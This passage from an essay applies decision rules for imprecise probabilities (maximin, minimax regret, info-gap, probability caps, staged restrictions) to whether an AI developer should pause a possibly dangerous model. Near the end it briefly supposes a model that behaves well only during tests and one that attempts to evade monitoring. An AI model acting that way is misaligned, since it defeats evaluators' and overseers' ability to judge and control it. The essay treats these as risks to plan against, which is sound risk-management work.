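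A developer could make a similar mistake with a pause. Suppose switching the model on or off costs $10 million each time, and the risk and the other costs are the same each week. Running the model for a week has an expected loss between $2.5 million and $250 million, and pausing it for a week costs $50 million. A developer who applies maximality week by week may run the model, pause it, restart it and pause it again. Running it for two weeks and then pausing it for two carries the same risk with two fewer switches, so the developer has wasted $20 million whatever the probability is.

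Elga considers several fixes. One is to use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains must be worth exactly $45 to the person. Evidence too vague to support a precise probability should not support a precise price either. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that refusing A makes the person more confident of rain, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather.

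The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects that once the person has refused A, B offers the same money at the same odds as if A had never been offered. Someone who cares only about money therefore has no reason to stick to the plan.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the argument does not defeat the worst-expectation rule. Someone who follows that rule can foresee that if they accept A, they will also accept B and be guaranteed $5, and that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and get nothing. They therefore accept both.

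Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds a rule that solves the puzzle, but then constructs a harder puzzle. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people who use ranges of probability can still make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule can be legitimate even if it allows someone to refuse both bets.

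Elga's objection to plans is also weaker for a company than for an individual. A developer can publish a four-week plan and make it hard to abandon. It can also apply maximality to whole plans instead of single weeks. This rules out switching back and forth, because a plan with one switch costs less at every probability.

### When evidence widens the range

Learning something can widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White gives the example of a fair coin. Someone has painted over its markings and written a statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You have no idea whether the statement is true. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 1/2.

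The coin lands with the statement showing. This means it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads is now the same as your probability for the statement, which could be anything from 0 to 1. You would have reached the same range if the denial had landed face up, so you knew before looking at the coin that you would end up with no useful opinion about heads.

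Dilation can make free information harmful to a developer. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, one safe and one with a 0.003 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe within four weeks. Nobody knows which is which, and a fair random draw has chosen the one to run, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.0015. The expected loss is $150 million, and the developer should keep the model running.

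Now suppose someone offers to tell the developer whether version A or version B was drawn. Either answer makes the chance of catastrophe a range from 0 to 0.003, because the named version could be the safe one or the faulty one. The upper expected loss is then $300 million, so under the worst-expectation rule the developer pauses at a cost of $200 million. Foreseeing this, the developer would pay up to $50 million not to find out which version is running. Elga makes the same objection, that the rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information.

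One reply is that the information is relevant. Imagine a committee whose members have different but precise opinions about which version is faulty. They all start with a probability of 0.0015, and after learning that version A is running, each reasonably moves up or down. The range widens because their disagreement, which had cancelled out before, now affects their probabilities. The members who move up on hearing "A" would have moved down on hearing "B", so the developer ends up with a different set of probabilities in each case, even though the ranges look the same.

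Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning ranges would not necessarily avoid them. These replies explain why the range widens, but they don't make it sensible to pay to avoid the news. The developer could avoid doing so by deciding, before the news arrives, to keep the model running whichever version is named, and by trying to find out which version is faulty.

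### Arbitrary endpoints and useless ranges

If the evidence is too weak to support a single probability, it may also be too weak to support exact endpoints for a range, such as 0.01 rather than 0.012. Replacing each endpoint with another range raises the same problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a practical answer: make the model of uncertainty only as complicated as the decision needs.

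How much the endpoints matter depends on the decision rule. Under maximality, the developer only needs to know whether the break-even probability of 0.002 is inside the range, and under the worst-expectation rule, only whether the upper end is above it. Changing the upper end from 0.01 to 0.005 or 0.1 therefore doesn't affect the result under either rule. Under Hurwicz's rule, lowering the upper end to 0.005 raises the weight it needs to justify a pause from 19% to 39%, and raising it to 0.1 reduces that weight to 2%.

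Some endpoints also follow from logic. In the earlier example, each of three safeguards had a 10% chance of failing. If the developer knows nothing about whether they tend to fail together, the chance that all three fail is between zero and 10%, so the expected loss is between zero and $10 billion. Any narrower range would need evidence about how their failures are related.

Another objection is that, with such a wide range, permissive rules forbid almost nothing when they are most needed. Jon Williamson argues that ranges lead to paralysis. Supporters reply that sometimes the evidence doesn't favour either option, and that a theory should be able to represent this. They distinguish such cases from indifference. A developer who was indifferent between pausing the model and keeping it deployed would pause as soon as pausing became $1 cheaper. With a range from 0.0001 to 0.01, both choices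 remain acceptable even if the cost of pausing falls from $200 million to $150 million.

This reply reasonably describes what the evidence supports, but a regulator can't enforce a rule that allows either choice. Someone also has to fix the set in advance, as with a ceiling or a cut-off. Otherwise a company could exploit the rule by adding one very optimistic expert, and its critics could force a pause under the worst-expectation rule by adding one very pessimistic one.

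New evidence can narrow a range enough to settle the choice, provided the range isn't too wide to begin with. Suppose the model passes a test that it would be ten times as likely to pass if no catastrophe were coming as if one were. The range falls to between about 0.00001 and 0.001, which makes the upper expected loss $101 million. Under every rule above, the developer should then keep the model running.

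If the range had started at 0 to 1, the test would have left it unchanged, because no result can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley, a leading advocate of imprecise probability, accepted it as a consequence of assuming complete ignorance, but noted that slightly narrower ranges can give reasonable results, though they may need a great deal of evidence. For example, the developer could lower an upper end of 0.9999 to 0.002 only with a result about 5 million times as likely without a catastrophe as with one.

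### A range for the loss

The loss may be as hard to quantify as the probability. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich argues that someone who lacks the relevant experience can be left with an imprecise utility however long they reflect. Nobody has the experience needed to put an exact value on a million deaths, let alone eight billion.

Suppose the developer can only say that the loss would be between $10 billion and $1 trillion. If the probability of that loss is between 0.0001 and 0.01, the expected loss from keeping the model deployed is between $1 million and $10 billion. The worst-expectation rule still requires a pause, and maximality still allows either choice. But under Hurwicz's rule, a weight of only 2% on the pessimistic end is now enough to require a pause.

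Using separate ranges for probability and loss can exaggerate the danger. Suppose one expert gives a $10 billion catastrophe a probability of 0.01, and another gives a $1 trillion catastrophe a probability of 0.0001. Both estimates imply an expected loss of $100 million, so both experts would keep the model running. But if the developer records one range for the probability and another for the loss, the worst case combines 0.01 with $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $10 billion, which neither expert believes. The developer should therefore record each expert's probability and loss as a pair.

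A range can also reflect a moral disagreement. Suppose a board can't decide whether to count extinction as an $80 quadrillion loss or cap the loss at $10 trillion, and the chance of extinction is between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Across that whole range, the developer should keep the model running if the board adopts the cap, because the expected loss is at most $100 million, and pause it if the board doesn't, because the expected loss is at least $8 billion. A safety test that leaves the probability within this range therefore can't settle whether to pause.

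If the board keeps both views in its set, maximality allows either choice, whereas averaging the two views let the unlimited loss dominate the result even at a 1% weight. The largest loss also dominates under the other rules. The worst-expectation rule requires a pause, and so does Hurwicz's rule if the pessimistic end gets more than 0.025% of the weight.

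## Rules that need no agreed probability

Experts may disagree so much that their estimates give no useful range. If one puts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe within four weeks at one in a billion and another at one in ten, the developer can't rule out either keeping the model running or pausing it. It can still compare the possible outcomes without weighting them by probability, or look for a plan that works tolerably under many assumptions. Aviation and nuclear power regulators instead set the highest risk they will accept, though they still need a probability to compare with that limit.

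### The least bad worst case

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald took the idea from game theory. As *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains, the decision-maker treats Nature as an opponent who always picks the most harmful outcome.

In the pause example, the worst outcome is a $100 billion loss if the model keeps running and a $200 million loss if the developer pauses it. A developer who compares only the worst outcomes should therefore pause, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion. Under the worst-expectation rule, the developer would keep the model running at those odds.

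In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst cases are either fairly probable or so bad that removing them may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. The third is a heavy-tailed distribution in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

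For this last case, Sunstein draws on the philosopher John Rawls in *‘We simply do not know’*. Rawls thought maximin made sense when people can't assign probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

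Real precautions usually cost more than that. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring in $2 billion a year and could at worst lose $10 million, maximin would require a ban, which makes little sense. Maximin is most defensible when the worst cases differ enormously, the possible gains are similar, and following it doesn't cause very large losses.

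A four-week pause of one model fits these conditions fairly well, since the possible catastrophe would cost 500 times as much as the pause. A permanent ban on advanced AI fits them badly, because it would give up large gains in health and income. Sunstein adds that a society that tried to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on preventing lesser disasters that have a 90% chance of happening.

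Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people have probabilities to work with. His reply is correct when people know nothing about the probabilities, but he also grants that such complete ignorance is rare. A developer who can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 1% usually still knows that it isn't 50%.

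Deciding which outcomes belong in the comparison is also hard. Gardiner would count only realistic threats, but calling a threat realistic already means roughly judging its probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with the most advanced AI. The comparison therefore uses the worst outcome that somebody has thought of and persuaded the others to take seriously, which may not be the worst possible.

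### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best available option in the same circumstances. A developer using minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the rule's use in climate economics, where maximin is often too conservative.

Suppose the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe is again between 0.0001 and 0.01. If the chance is 0.01, the expected loss from keeping the model running is $800 million higher than from pausing it. If the chance is 0.0001, the expected loss from pausing is $190 million higher. The largest possible regret is therefore $800 million for running the model and $190 million for pausing it, so a developer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should pause.

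With only these two options, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, 0.00505. Its result therefore depends on the endpoints, which the experts may dispute. If the developer allowed any probability from 0 to 1, the midpoint would be 0.5, and the developer would have to pause for any loss above $400 million.

The result also depends on which options the developer lists. Suppose it could instead offer the model to more customers, which would bring in $700 million over the four weeks but make a catastrophe five times as likely.

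| Option | Expected loss at 0.0001 | Expected loss at 0.01 | Largest regret without expansion | Largest regret with expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $10 million | $1 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| Pause | $200 million | $200 million | $190 million | $850 million |
| Expand | A gain of $650 million | $4.3 billion | Not listed | $4.1 billion |

Expansion has by far the largest regret, so the developer would reject it. But listing it changes the choice from pausing to keeping, because the developer now compares a pause with the profit it could have made from expanding. Even if a missed profit is a real loss, that doesn't explain why an option the developer would never choose should decide between the other two. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could add tempting options until it got the answer it wanted, so a regulator using this rule would have to set the list of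 options.

### When pausing can also cause a catastrophe

The comparisons above assume that a pause can't itself lead to a catastrophe. But it could, if users moved to a less safe rival or if the pause delayed repairs to flaws in hospital or power-station software.

Under maximin, the decision changes from pausing the suspect model to keeping it running if a $100 billion catastrophe is also possible during a pause. The worst outcome of pausing is then a loss of $100.2 billion, because the developer also loses the $200 million, while the worst outcome of keeping the model running is still a loss of $100 billion. This holds even if keeping it running is 10,000 times more likely to end in disaster. Maximin is therefore a poor guide unless at least one option has no catastrophic outcomes.

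Rules that use the highest plausible probability handle this better. The table assumes that keeping the model running has a 0.01% to 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that pausing causes a catastrophe ranges from zero to the figure in the first column, and the two chances can vary separately.

| Highest chance from pausing | Highest expected loss of pausing | Largest regret of pausing | Worst-expectation rule | Minimax regret |
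|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $190 million | Pause | Pause |
| 0.5% | $700 million | $690 million | Pause | Pause |
| 0.7% | $900 million | $890 million | Pause | Keep |
| 1% | $1.2 billion | $1.19 billion | Keep | Keep |

Keeping the model still has a highest expected loss of $1 billion and a largest regret of $800 million. Both rules therefore favour pausing if the added chance is at most 0.5%, and keeping the model if it could be as high as 1%. The worst-expectation rule switches from pausing to keeping when the upper limit on the added chance is 0.8%, and minimax regret switches at about 0.6%.

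A 0.5% chance is high for this kind of side effect, since it means that about one such pause in 200 would cause a $100 billion disaster. A developer that gives such a figure should have to explain how the disaster would happen, as it would for one caused by the suspect model. A regulator may be able to lower the chance, for instance by making rivals whose models have the same fault pause at the same time, or by letting software repair teams keep their access.

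### How wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate could be before an option became unacceptable. A handbook announced by DMDU (2019), a society that studies decisions under deep uncertainty, includes it among five approaches to such decisions. In the pause example, it could work as follows.

1. The developer makes its best estimates. Suppose it puts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at 0.001 if it keeps the model running and 0.0005 if it pauses.
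2. It sets the largest expected loss it will accept, say $700 million.
3. It multiplies each estimate by larger and larger factors until the expected loss reaches that limit. Keeping the model reaches it at 0.007, seven times the estimate. Pausing reaches it at 0.005, ten times the estimate.
4. It chooses the option that can tolerate the larger error, which is pausing.

The developer doesn't have to say how likely each error is, but the result depends heavily on the starting estimates. If the estimate for pausing were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, pausing could tolerate only a fivefold error, and the developer should keep the model running. The limit matters too. With the original estimates and a limit of $300 million, keeping the model running could tolerate a threefold error, compared with only a twofold error for pausing.

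The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for searching outwards from a single estimate when that estimate may be little better than a guess. I think this is a serious objection for AI catastrophes, where two reasonable experts may start from estimates that differ a hundredfold. The method is more useful when a developer has a fairly good estimate and wants to know how precise it has to be for the decision.

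### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation, tests plans against many sets of assumptions instead of starting from a best estimate. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle of four steps. First, the people involved agree on their goals, the possible plans and what they are uncertain about. Analysts then run a computer model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Next, they search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. Finally, they compare the plans' advantages and costs, revise the plans to deal with the failures, and repeat the process.

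RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry it out. The agency counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and coping with shortages cost at least 20% more than its best estimate.

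The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Costs were high when three things happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the share of that water reaching the underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Without that combination, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then added a check every five years, with further action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to start some recycling and water-storage projects early, which brought the number to 25. More early measures would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

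These figures are counts of simulations, so 120 failures out of 200 doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. The count would change if the analysts included more wet futures or more dry ones. The list of conditions under which the plan fails is more reliable, and the agency can use it to decide what to watch for.

Factual disputes sometimes depend on a single assumption. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities to study whether US government support for terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. Two official bodies had concluded that it would, because they assumed that without the programme Congress would not compensate uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed that conclusion.

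A small version for the pause example might combine three probabilities (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01) with three losses ($10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion). Suppose a plan fails if its expected loss is above $300 million. Keeping the model running then fails in three of the nine cases. Two have a probability of 0.01 and a loss of $100 billion or $1 trillion, and the third has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of $1 trillion.

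The developer could revise the plan by blocking the model's most dangerous uses, such as running unsupervised with access to other companies' systems. If that cost $60 million over four weeks and removed 80% of the risk, the plan would fail only in the case that combines a 0.01 chance with a $1 trillion loss. A pause that removed all the risk would never fail, but it would cost more than the restriction in six of the nine cases. The developer still has to decide whether preventing the one remaining failure is worth the extra cost.

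Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) recommends that US agencies consider such methods for catastrophic risks but does not claim that any one is best. Sytsma's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025) applies Robust Decision Making to AI's economic effects, testing 81 combinations of incentives in thousands of simulated futures. The best combinations all strongly encouraged improvements in tasks that machines already do. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the method largely untested for decisions about releasing or restricting advanced models. No current model of an AI catastrophe is as well founded as a model of a region's water supply.

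### Limits on the chance of catastrophe

A probability cap forbids any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

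According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers derived the aviation figure from a target accident rate. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and the new target was fewer than one. The engineers assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each failure a hundredth of the target rate, or less than one accident per billion flight-hours.

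The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) also defines this level of risk in words. A failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, a failure exactly at the numerical limit has about a 5% chance of happening at least once.

Aviation engineers can test parts and count faults over millions of flight-hours. AI developers have no comparable record. A cap on the probability of catastrophe would spare them from agreeing on a loss figure, but they would still have to estimate the probability without that kind of data. If experts' estimates run from 0.0001 to 0.01, a regulator can't apply a cap of 0.001 until it decides whose estimate to use.

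Some safety rules avoid probabilities altogether. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that an aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires evidence from measurements and tests for certification, and doesn't accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them.

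An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that it can shut down every copy of a model within an hour, even with its main monitoring system switched off. Passing this test would not prove the model was safe. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine such requirements with probability estimates, but concede that nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose model might cause. They also argue that the probability of some extremely severe harms must be zero, which no evidence about current models could establish.

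### Caps proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a cap on AI risk might limit how much a model may raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. Fixing the cap in advance makes it harder for a company to see the results first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use caps mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and would not decide whether to release a model based on a cap alone. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set a cap.

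Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a preset limit before allowing deployment.

Some developers instead measure only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, such as their previous model or a competitor's. This makes sense if a pause would send users to an equally dangerous rival. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns, however, that the total risk can grow unnoticed as the baseline shifts. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from.

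### The price hidden in a cap

A cap appears to avoid putting a price on catastrophe. But suppose the limit is one in 10,000 for each four-week period and the model's risk is only just above it. The developer must then spend $200 million on a pause that removes a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe. That is worthwhile only if the loss is at least

$200 million ÷ 0.0001 = $2 trillion

The same calculation gives a price for any other cap.

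| Cap for each four weeks | Implied loss | Equivalent deaths at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | $200 trillion | 20 million |
| 1 in a billion | $200 quadrillion | 20 billion |

The last row implies more deaths than there are people, so a regulator who copied the aviation number would need another reason for it, such as concern for future generations.

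These prices apply when the risk is just above the cap and the pause removes all of it. If a $200 million precaution only lowered the risk from 1.1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the implied loss would be $20 trillion. If the model's risk were 1%, the pause would be worthwhile for any loss above $20 billion.

A single cap also treats different catastrophes alike. With a cap of one in 10,000, the developer might have to spend $200 million to prevent a $1 billion catastrophe whose expected loss is about $100,000. The same cap would let it keep running a model whose chance of causing extinction is just under one in 10,000, an expected loss of nearly $8 trillion if extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often use several limits, with lower probabilities for more severe harms. But a regulator who sets those limits has to decide how much worse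 one catastrophe is than another, so most of the argument about loss figures remains.

For risks between its two limits, the UK nuclear regulator requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, a developer would have to accept a $200 million pause whenever it prevented an expected loss above $20 million. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the threshold would be a probability of 0.0002, a tenth of the usual break-even figure.

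*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this principle for AI because, in a standard risk assessment, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle helps only if someone gives the catastrophe a finite value or decides what is practicable on other grounds.

A cap can also forbid every option. If keeping the model and pausing it each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, neither would satisfy a one-in-10,000 limit. The regulator would need a second rule for these cases, such as choosing the option with the lower risk.

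### Limiting access in stages

A developer often has options besides keeping a model fully available or switching it off for four weeks. It can apply the restriction described above, which costs $60 million and removes 80% of the risk. It can also restrict or pause the model for a week, test it, and then decide about the other three weeks.

The table assumes that the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is either 0.0001 or 0.01 and that pausing adds no risk. It also assumes that costs and risks are the same every week and that the tests identify the correct probability by the end of the first week. The developer then restores full access if the risk is low and pauses if it is high.

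| Plan | Expected loss at 0.0001 | Expected loss at 0.01 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $10 million | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Pause for four weeks | $200 million | $200 million | $190 million |
| Restrict for four weeks | $62 million | $260 million | $60 million |
| Pause for a week, then decide | $58 million | $200 million | $48 million |
| Restrict for a week, then decide | $23 million | $215 million | $15 million |

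Pausing for a week and then deciding is never worse than pausing for four weeks, and it costs much less if the risk turns out to be low. Restricting for a week has the smallest maximum regret, and its highest expected loss is only $15 million more than that of a full pause. A board whose members prefer different rules could reasonably accept either staged plan.

The advantage of the staged plans depends on the tests finishing in time and giving the right answer. If the true probability were 0.01 and the tests wrongly cleared a dangerous model one time in ten, the expected loss from a one-week restriction would rise from $215 million to $275 million. Such errors could be much more common if the model behaved well only during tests.

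Restricting the model is also useful when a pause could cause a catastrophe by driving users elsewhere. Suppose a pause could raise the chance of catastrophe this way by up to 0.5 percentage points, but blocking only the riskiest tasks would add no such risk because most users would stay. The highest expected loss would then be $700 million for a four-week pause and $260 million for a four-week restriction. The restriction would beat both pausing the model and keeping it unrestricted under the worst-expectation rule and minimax regret.

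A restriction that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 80% might still leave it above a cap. If the model's original chance of catastrophe is 1%, the restriction leaves 0.2%, which is 20 times a one-in-10,000 limit.

Like the water agency, a developer can decide in advance what it will monitor and what result will trigger the next step. It should first block uses in which a single mistake could do permanent harm, such as releasing software that spreads by itself. It might then restore access for one group of users at a time after successful tests, and withdraw the whole model if it found another attempt to evade monitoring.
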